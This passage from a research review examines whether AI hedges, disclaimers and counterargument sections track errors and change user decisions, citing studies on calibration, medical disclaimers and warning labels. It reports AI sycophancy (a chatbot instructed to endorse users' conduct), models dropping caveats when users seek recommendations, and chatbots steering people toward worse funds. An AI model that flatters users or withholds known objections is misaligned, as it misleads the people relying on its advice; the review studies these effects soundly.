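Hedges were also less informative when the question left out the main thing it referred to. On complete questions, the models hedged 22.3 percent of wrong answers and 8.2 percent of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. On incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3 percent of wrong answers and 16.4 percent of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. The models hedged more when they had to guess what the question meant, but much of the extra hedging was on correct guesses.

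A model might still use hedges consistently, even if it doesn't use "perhaps" to mean what a person would. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. They treated fewer contradictions as a sign of higher confidence, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge.

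On new questions from the same dataset, GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge was off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset it was off by 0.26, so a reader who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in one subject would misread it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller and closer together (0.08 and 0.12), but its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes small errors easy to achieve. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of that similarity came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

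Models seem to lose some information when they put their confidence into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the calibration of four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. A signal is well calibrated if, say, answers with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. The probability that a model internally assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then verbal hedges, and lastly confidence that the model stated as a number.

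Good calibration alone does not make a warning useful. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors that the model does not see

A model may be able to find an error in someone else's text and still miss it in its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, keeping everything else the same. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't be the reason it misses the error in its own answer.

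Tsui calls the difference a self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrects 80 percent of errors in a user's message corrects only about 28 percent of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since the usual collections of example answers contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

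Asking for a failure analysis after the answer may not expose most errors. In the experiment above, Tsui planted the errors, many of them in arithmetic that the models could easily do. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of the mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected, even when the mistakes were presented as someone else's. They may not have known the right answers to the rest.

Prompting a model to look for errors also creates false alarms. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama3-8B, a small model. When they simply asked it the same question again, it kept 90.9 percent of its right answers and corrected 29.3 percent of its wrong ones. When they prompted it to look for errors, it corrected 48.7 percent of its wrong answers but kept only 67.8 percent of its right ones. If 80 percent of the initial answers were right, the first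 prompt would leave accuracy at about 79 percent and the second would cut it to 64 percent. The model was revising its own answers rather than warning a reader, and newer models may do better, but asking for objections could produce the same mix of real errors and false alarms.

A developer can look for errors without asking the model about them by sampling several answers to the same question. Different answers probably indicate uncertainty, so the developer could attach a warning when the answers differ. This method misses any error that the model repeats.

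Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, finds that reasoning makes such repetition more common. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. Two randomly chosen wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter version to the same problem in a mathematics benchmark matched 30 percent of the time with reasoning off and 49 percent of the time with it on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

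Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the sampled answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. A disagreement warning on a reasoning model would have fewer errors to catch, but would tend to miss a larger share of them. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the difficult science questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. That figure is approximate because the runs came from students and nobody logged the model versions.

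Adding other signs of confidence did not help much. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting each sampled answer by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers with a high internal probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. If a developer tuned a warning to this signal and then changed the reasoning setting in the next version of a product, the warning could flag the answers that were more likely to be correct.

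### Caution that depends on how the user asks

A model that can identify a weakness may mention it only in response to certain questions. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business findings that showed a correlation without establishing a cause. In one, firms that adopted AI had labour costs 15 percent lower on average, but they may have differed from other firms in size and industry. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounding factor or reverse causation.

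When the user asked for an academic examination of a finding, 91.7 to 100 percent of responses were cautious, depending on the model. When the user asked for management advice on the same finding, 6.7 to 18.3 percent were. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

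Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". This time, between 73.3 and 100 percent of the responses were cautious. The models could evidently raise the objections but left them out when the user seemed to want a plan. The caveat is therefore likely to be missing when the payroll owner asks which supplier to choose.

The academic prompt also included an instruction to consider causal relationships, which makes the difference in percentages somewhat less surprising. The more serious limitation is that every scenario called for caution, so a model that raised the same doubts about any finding, including one from a well-run randomised trial, would have scored 100 percent. The follow-up prompt produces more caveats, but calculating its likelihood ratio would also require testing it on matching findings that do support the recommendation.

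The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and the stronger models released since then may hedge differently. A developer would have to repeat the counts for each new model because both the error rate and the hedging can change.

### What readers infer from the wording

A model's internal confidence in an answer can't help readers who don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. Participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The study compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers.

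The models' probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the internal probability. In those trials, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers distinguished right from wrong answers better than readers of the ordinary explanations had.

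But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose their own answers, matching the wording did not make those answers more accurate. Participants had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on its answers, and the task gave them no way to check. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Experiments in which users see hedged advice and then decide test the wording more fully.

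### How often models warn, and about what

The measured frequency of medical disclaimers depends heavily on what researchers count. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022, when the only model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

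The paper also reports that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with the paper's result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that added disclaimers to 68.8 percent of its chest X-ray answers, so the figures for text are safer to quote.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Of 908 responses from four models to real patients' queries, 97 percent advised seeing a medical professional. But Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice, and they deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor, which Reis and colleagues included. Reis and colleagues also used queries from people describing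 undiagnosed symptoms, whereas Sharma and colleagues used common web searches.

Disclaimer rates also vary with the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9 percent of its answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of low back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every text answer but to none of their answers about images.

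These rates don't show whether disclaimers were more common on wrong answers. If they were equally common on right and wrong answers, readers lost no information about which answers to reject when disclaimers became rarer after 2022, although they may have lost a general reminder to be careful. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers on 80.7 percent of its mental health answers and 0.3 percent of its answers about medication safety, which suggests that its disclaimers depended more on the topic than on whether the answer was wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate image models used fewer disclaimers, but this compares whole models and doesn't show whether any one model put more disclaimers on its wrong answers.

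In the study by Reis and colleagues, all four models gave stronger advice to see a doctor as the symptoms became more serious, and only 2 of GPT-4o's 23 urgent referrals went to low-urgency cases. This is useful because a mistake about a serious symptom does more harm, which makes a check more worthwhile. But the researchers did not assess whether the medical advice was accurate, so the referrals could have been equally common on right and wrong answers to questions of the same urgency.

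Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, compared how often the models' answers had disclaimers with how often they were potentially harmful. They described ten eye problems to each model five times and judged which answers could cause harm. For DeepSeek R1, the two rates were almost unrelated. Its five answers about a scratched cornea and its five about sudden double vision were all potentially harmful, but all the cornea answers had disclaimers and none of the double-vision answers did. For ChatGPT-4o, harmful advice was slightly more common where disclaimers were rarer. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, but these results don't support treating a medical disclaimer as a sign of a bad answer.

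### Generic lists of risks

A model asked for a list of risks will produce one, but the list may apply to almost any plan. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models asked about the risks of an AI system tend to offer familiar ones, such as privacy and bias, and miss harms that are particular to the system or arise from how people use it. For the payroll move, the equivalent would be a list of data security, staff resistance and hidden costs. These are real risks of changing supplier, but the model would list them whether the notice period was thirty days or six months.

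Zhou and colleagues tried to overcome this by having a model play many people with a stake in the system, from developers to regulators, and pass ideas to one another. For a companion chatbot, the resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and were no less plausible or severe. In a workshop, people who started from these lists also identified more risks than people who started from a list by AI practitioners.

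A novel risk can be as irrelevant to a decision as a familiar one, though, and the ratings covered novelty, plausibility and severity, not whether the risks came true. To test whether such lists help distinguish plans that will fail from plans that will succeed, a developer could generate them for past plans whose outcomes the model has not learned, and count how often the serious objections are to plans that failed.

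## What caveats and expressions of uncertainty change

A warning can appear mostly when a model is wrong and still not change readers' decisions. Most experiments on caveats have tested the simplest kind, a fixed sentence that appears with every answer. Such a sentence can help only by prompting people to check or think, and only if they can work out for themselves whether the answer is right.

### Generic warnings

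Kıyak and colleagues tested how medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses responded to the familiar warning that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that the warning made no significant difference to how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice. They report only advice-taking overall, so their review doesn't show whether the warning led students to follow less wrong advice and more right advice.

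The same review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that tested countermeasures to AI-written misinformation, including source information and a general disclaimer. An intervention that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 199 students in a Canadian university's database course. The students could use a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that earned bonus marks. On the first question, they had to select all the correct options from a list of five. They answered alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

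The tutor often explained this question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Of the students who saw the reminder, 42 percent left their answers unchanged, compared with 36 percent of the others. Based on the paper's breakdown, students made an average of about 1.0 changes with the reminder and 1.3 without it. The researchers conclude that such disclaimers may reduce overreliance when the advice is wrong.

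General wariness could also explain the smaller number of changes. Bo and colleagues later tested nearly the same sentence on good advice as well as bad, in their 400-person experiment with law school admission questions. These are the shares of cases in which participants who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer:

| Version of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
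|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer moved both figures in the right direction. Among people who saw it, those who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice, which did not happen in the other groups. The disclaimer took participants hardly any extra time.

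Neither change was statistically significant on its own, though. Only the ratio between the two columns rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's twelve times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and this was the only comparison with a p-value below 0.05. If no intervention had any effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is lower, but one result at p = 0.04 is still weak evidence.

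The disclaimer also did not improve appropriate reliance in the second task, where people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. With plain advice, participants moved more than halfway to the AI's estimate in 80 percent of the cases where doing so would help them and 61 percent of the cases where it would not. With the disclaimer, the figures were 74 and 53 percent. Neither drop was significant, but the pattern looks more like people becoming warier of the advice in general than getting better at judging when to follow it.

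In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues measured what people intended to do. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two AI chats, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and fatigue. Half of the participants also saw a note under each answer, warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advising them to check authoritative sources. Next to the note were labels such as "authoritative source A", which did not refer to real documents.

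People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to verify the answer (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but about the same intention to rely on it (4.97 against 5.03). They also opened an optional panel about sources more often (42 percent against 27 percent), although the adjusted difference could be due to chance.

The researchers report better "trust calibration", but they calculated it by subtracting the intention to verify from the intention to rely. Someone who intends to check everything therefore gets a better score whether the AI is right or wrong, and the study did not compare right and wrong advice. Stating an intention to check in a survey also takes little effort, whereas checking in real use requires finding a source and reading it.

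### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

Warnings that describe how an AI tends to mislead people are more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but they are still the same on every answer.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat, with one of three messages:

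- The chatbot is an AI.
- It is an AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- It may do so, and this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter label and 0.16 with the longer one, and trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 with each. But participants remained about as convinced that they had been in the right (falls of 0.08 and 0.09, neither significant) and about as willing to repair the relationship.

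The researchers describe this as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how much it influences them, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The significant fall in performance trust (0.11) is barely larger than the non-significant fall in people's belief that they were right (0.09). The margins of error for that belief include a fall of 0.19 or 0.20, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers chose before the experiment as the smallest effect of interest. The labels may therefore have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, but a large reduction is very unlikely.

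Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the sycophancy warning was always true. The experiment can't show whether the same warning would lead people to dismiss reassurance they deserved.

A warning about political persuasion had a clearer effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their views on a political issue and then discussed it with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which usually argued against those views. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

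The warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent. That figure averages the percentage reductions across issues and types of argument. The average reduction in points was 2.1 on the 100-point attitude scale. People who saw no warning shifted by an estimated 8.4 points, so by this measure the warnings reduced attitude change by about a quarter. They did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

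The difference from the sycophancy experiment may come from which side the AI took. Once warned, people have a motive to resist someone who argues against them, but less of one to resist someone who tells them they behaved well. The timing also differed. Participants read the persuasion warning before they started, while the sycophancy banner stayed above the chat. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

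Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the AI would argue for. This specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference well within chance. The extra detail probably added little because the AI's position became obvious once it began to argue. A caveat about an unread contract is different because the reader might never discover the problem otherwise.

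Smaller attitude changes aren't necessarily better either, because the AI's argument might have been good. The researchers call for tests of whether such warnings preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

A warning can also work without making people more likely to report noticing manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in AI conversations, one intervention shown during the conversation made participants less likely to comply, but no more likely to flag the tactics or to say afterwards that they had been aware of them. Self-reports can therefore miss a real effect. Similarly, lower trust in the sycophancy experiment did not guarantee a change in what people intended to do.

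### Doubt within the answer

Unlike a standing disclaimer, a hedge can be varied by the model from one answer to the next. The hedge's value depends on how well it tracks errors and how readers interpret the wording.

Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people medical answers from an AI search engine, with doubt expressed either in the first person or impersonally. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but..." were less effective. That summary does not cover correct answers. Readers may take the impersonal version as a comment on medical knowledge rather than on the answer itself.

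In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the interface highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. As the table above shows, people switched to wrong advice less often (38 percent, down from 56) but also switched to right advice less often (52 percent, down from 66). The second fall was not statistically significant. If it is real, and the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would prevent about 11 switches to a right answer and fewer than 4 switches to a wrong one. On these figures, highlighting would increase the number of correct choices about when to switch only if the AI were right in fewer than 56 percent of disagreements.

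Leaving the answer unstated had a similar drawback. When participants in the jar task had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to get the AI's estimate, the share who moved towards it at all fell from 91 to 67 percent in cases where it would have helped them, and from 85 to 57 percent in cases where it would not. Some people probably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing.

#### One score, several scores or coloured words

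Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty. They recruited 192 US residents with degrees and no medical occupation, and gave each person eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

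- One group saw the answer without any measure of uncertainty.
- One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw individual words shaded in darker red the less probable the model had found them.

| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decision accuracy |
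|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| For each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI by about six points, whether its answer was right or wrong, though a designer would expect a display of doubt to reduce agreement. The unshaded words may have made most of the answer look certain. Uncertainty estimates from language models are also often too confident, according to the paper.

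Because half of the answers were wrong, the extra wrong answers that users accepted cancelled out the extra right ones. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the same changes in acceptance would raise accuracy by about 3.6 points without any improvement in users' judgment.

The differences between groups are uncertain. Each group made 192 judgments of wrong answers, too few to detect moderate changes reliably. In a second analysis in the same paper, the first group's acceptance rate for wrong answers is 47.2 percent instead of 51.7 percent.

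Participants who saw the diagram of arguments checked less. They opened links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent for the group without uncertainty scores, and searched the web on 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. They also reported relying on the AI as a source more often. One wrote that they hadn't verified the answers because the AI had already summarised the key information.

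Less checking would be fine if people checked the right answers less and the wrong ones just as much. There was some sign of this, as participants who saw the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9 percent) as when it was right (15.7 percent), while the group without scores showed no significant difference. Yet both groups accepted about 52 percent of wrong answers. Evidently, checking more selectively didn't help people who could not find or recognise the right answer. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

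Of the three displays, this one is most like a written failure analysis because it includes arguments against the main claim. It suggests that people may skip an outside check after reading a detailed account of doubts. The payroll owner might read three well-written objections, feel that someone has examined the plan, and never open the contract.

### Saying where a system tends to fail

Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. None of the generic warnings did as well. The review calls such targeted cues promising but says the evidence is limited.

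An invented example shows why this could work even if the description never mentions a particular answer. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time on two-thirds of questions and 50 percent of the time on the rest, which makes it right 80 percent of the time overall. Someone who knows which questions are in the difficult third can check those answers and accept the others. Of every 100 answers, they would check 33, which would include about 17 of the 20 errors. If they picked 33 answers at random, those would include about 7.

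For the payroll owner, such a description might read, "This assistant often gets costs wrong when it has not seen the contract." It would come from testing the assistant on many cases, so it could reveal weaknesses that the model can't detect while writing its answer. But someone has to do the testing, and a description of one model may be wrong about its successor. The reader also has to notice that the description applies to their question.

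A specific caveat would save the reader that last step by pointing to the notice clause in this contract. None of the experiments above tested such a caveat. Word shading and argument scores show where a problem might be, but the reader still has to work out what might be wrong and how to check it. Cabrera's result is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence for caveats that models write themselves.

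### Do disclaimers raise trust by sounding honest?

A disclaimer could also backfire by making the AI seem candid. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports this reaction in a survey of 52 people, who each rated about ten short texts on finance, health and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

The evidence for the honesty effect comes from participants' written comments. One said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The comments show that some people react this way, but not how many, or whether they outnumber people whom the same disclaimer makes more cautious. Participants also made no decisions, so we don't know whether the extra confidence would have led them to follow bad advice.

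Todkar asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, and its placement had no significant effect on their answers. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for bold text, 3.26 for a banner and 3.23 for ordinary text. When there was no disclaimer, people still rated its influence at 3.12. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on other texts, or choosing a number near the middle. Most of the reported influence therefore can't have come from the disclaimer shown. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, but that doesn't show whether the disclaimer raised or lowered it.

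Larger experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Moral trust, which should rise if warnings make an AI seem honest, fell in the sycophancy experiment, which had fifty times as many participants. Yu and colleagues also found slightly lower trustworthiness ratings with their warning (5.20 against 5.39 out of 7), and Orchinik and Rand found no significant change in trust.

These are not ideal tests, because the warnings came from the interface or the researchers rather than from the AI. An admission makes an adviser look candid only if the adviser makes it. For example, a notice on a car lot saying that the dealer exaggerates doesn't make the dealer look honest.

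The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment meets that condition, since the AI itself said that it might not know enough about the user's situation. People who saw the disclaimer followed less of the wrong advice in the law school task and no more of it in the jar task, whereas they should have followed more if the AI's candour had made them less wary. They also rated the advice as less helpful. On this evidence, generic disclaimers probably don't raise trust on average, though they may for some readers.

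Specific caveats could have a different effect from those that appear under every answer, because a sentence like "You did not attach the contract, so check the notice clause" sounds more like a frank admission. Researchers could test this by giving people advice with two errors and a caveat that identifies only one. If the admission makes readers trust the rest of the advice more, they should miss the other error more often than people who saw the same advice without a caveat.

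### What users do after a hedge in real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are being studied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. An AI classifier labelled those responses "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either.

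Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers. Both responses tended to follow expressions of uncertainty, as they did most of the other features studied. Only expressions of uncertainty showed an overall tilt towards checking rather than challenging that was distinguishable from chance, and it was small. The tilt also appeared within conversations about technical problems, where users may respond to a hedge by asking about their particular set-up. The researchers counted disclaimers separately and found no such tilt for them.

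This doesn't establish that hedges make people check, because models may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would have asked more about anyway. The researchers adjusted for topic, length, the model used and other factors, but those can't fully capture difficulty. The conversations also don't show whether the answers were right, so there is no way to tell whether users questioned the answers that were wrong. Someone who checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it would count as accepting it.

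Checking, as the study uses the term, is also weaker than verification, because users took their questions back to the same assistant. Many had little else to check its answers against. In exchanges that involved a checkable claim, 31.9 percent of the recorded answers appealed to research, experts or other outside authorities, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address.

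## What counterargument sections change

Unlike most of the caveats above, a counterargument section spells out reasons to reject the advice, and its effect probably depends on what the model does with them. The payroll assistant could handle a worry about year-to-date figures in any of four ways:

| Design | Text accompanying the payroll advice |
|---|---|
| Objection raised and rebutted | "You may worry about carrying over the year-to-date figures. The new supplier does this for most new clients, so the risk is small." |
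| Objection left standing | "Carrying over the year-to-date figures in the middle of the tax year could go wrong." |
| Balanced cases | A case for moving and a case for staying, equally long, with no recommendation |
| Separate critique | A second model, or a fresh session of the same one, reads the advice and replies: "This assumes that the old supplier will export the figures. Nothing in the conversation shows that it will." |

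The first two differ by little more than a sentence, but research on human persuasion suggests that they push readers in opposite directions.

### Objections that the model answers

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his 1999 meta-analysis. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing arguments (r = 0.08, across 42 studies), but less persuasive when they only mentioned them (r = −0.05, across 65 studies). *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 different messages.

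These effects are small. If equal numbers of readers see each version and half of all readers accept the advice, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 percent accept it when the objection is refuted and 46 percent accept the one-sided version. When the objection is left unanswered, 47.5 percent accept the advice, compared with 52.5 percent when no objection is included.

The effects of counterarguments on persuasion also vary from one message to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 107 studies with 20,111 people, covering both messages that rebut an objection and messages that leave it unanswered. The average effect was almost exactly zero, partly because the effects of the two kinds cancel out. The researchers estimated that a similar new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.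 A developer therefore can't assume that a rebuttal will make a given piece of advice more convincing, or that an unanswered objection will make it less so.

Still, the average result matters because these studies measured whether people agreed with a message, regardless of whether it was right. Take the earlier user who saw no warning, accepted 72 of 80 right answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones, and so made 76 correct decisions. Suppose that reading rebutted objections persuades this user to accept half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers they would have rejected. They now accept 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 76 to 78 percent, but their overreliance rises from 80 to 90 percent. The objections look like self-criticism but persuade the user to accept more advice, right or wrong, which improves accuracy because the AI is usually right.

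This is a prediction. No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI advice with objections to it refuted, left unanswered or omitted, and then assessed their decisions separately for right and wrong advice. The experiment would be easy to run, since the three versions would differ by only a few sentences.

Findings on human-written counterarguments may carry over to AI-written ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between messages written by language models and by people (g = 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied widely between studies, and similar average persuasiveness doesn't show that people respond to rebuttals from AI and from people in the same way.

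An AI can persuade people to follow bad advice as well as good. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Disclosing a motive is different from raising an objection, but this result gives little reason to expect that one candid sentence would offset an otherwise one-sided case.

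A rebuttal could help if it makes people read more critically. O'Keefe also summarizes experiments that varied how much thought people gave to a message, often by changing how relevant the topic was to them. Strong arguments generally persuaded people more than weak ones, and the gap widened when people thought harder. If the owner stops to ask whether "most new clients" includes firms with night-shift allowances, a poor rebuttal might help them notice that the advice is poor. But if they notice only that the assistant has considered the problem, the rebuttal will reassure them whether or not the advice is sound.

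#### One-sided explanations as the baseline

Without a counterargument section, AI advice often comes with an explanation that only supports it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

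The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Making the text more persuasive did not increase reliance further. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 outperformed the AI when given no explanation and 25 when given a neutral one, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups. The lower numbers in the persuasive groups could be due to chance. The experiment suggests that even a plainly worded case for the AI's answer makes people less discerning, so a counterargument section would have to offset that effect before it could improve decisions.

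#### Answering the objection the user is likely to have

A rebuttal can also teach the user something, particularly if it addresses a mistake they were about to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* describes a system that recommends exercises. A second model predicted what an ordinary person would choose, and the system explained why its own choice was better, covering only the differences between the two. A similar explanation for payroll might be, "You might expect to save trouble by waiting for the new tax year, but your current contract renews before then."

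The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human choice learned significantly more, as measured by their unaided decisions, than people who saw an ordinary list of reasons for the AI's choice. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People learned somewhat less when the explanations used a random alternative for the contrast, though that difference was only marginally significant.

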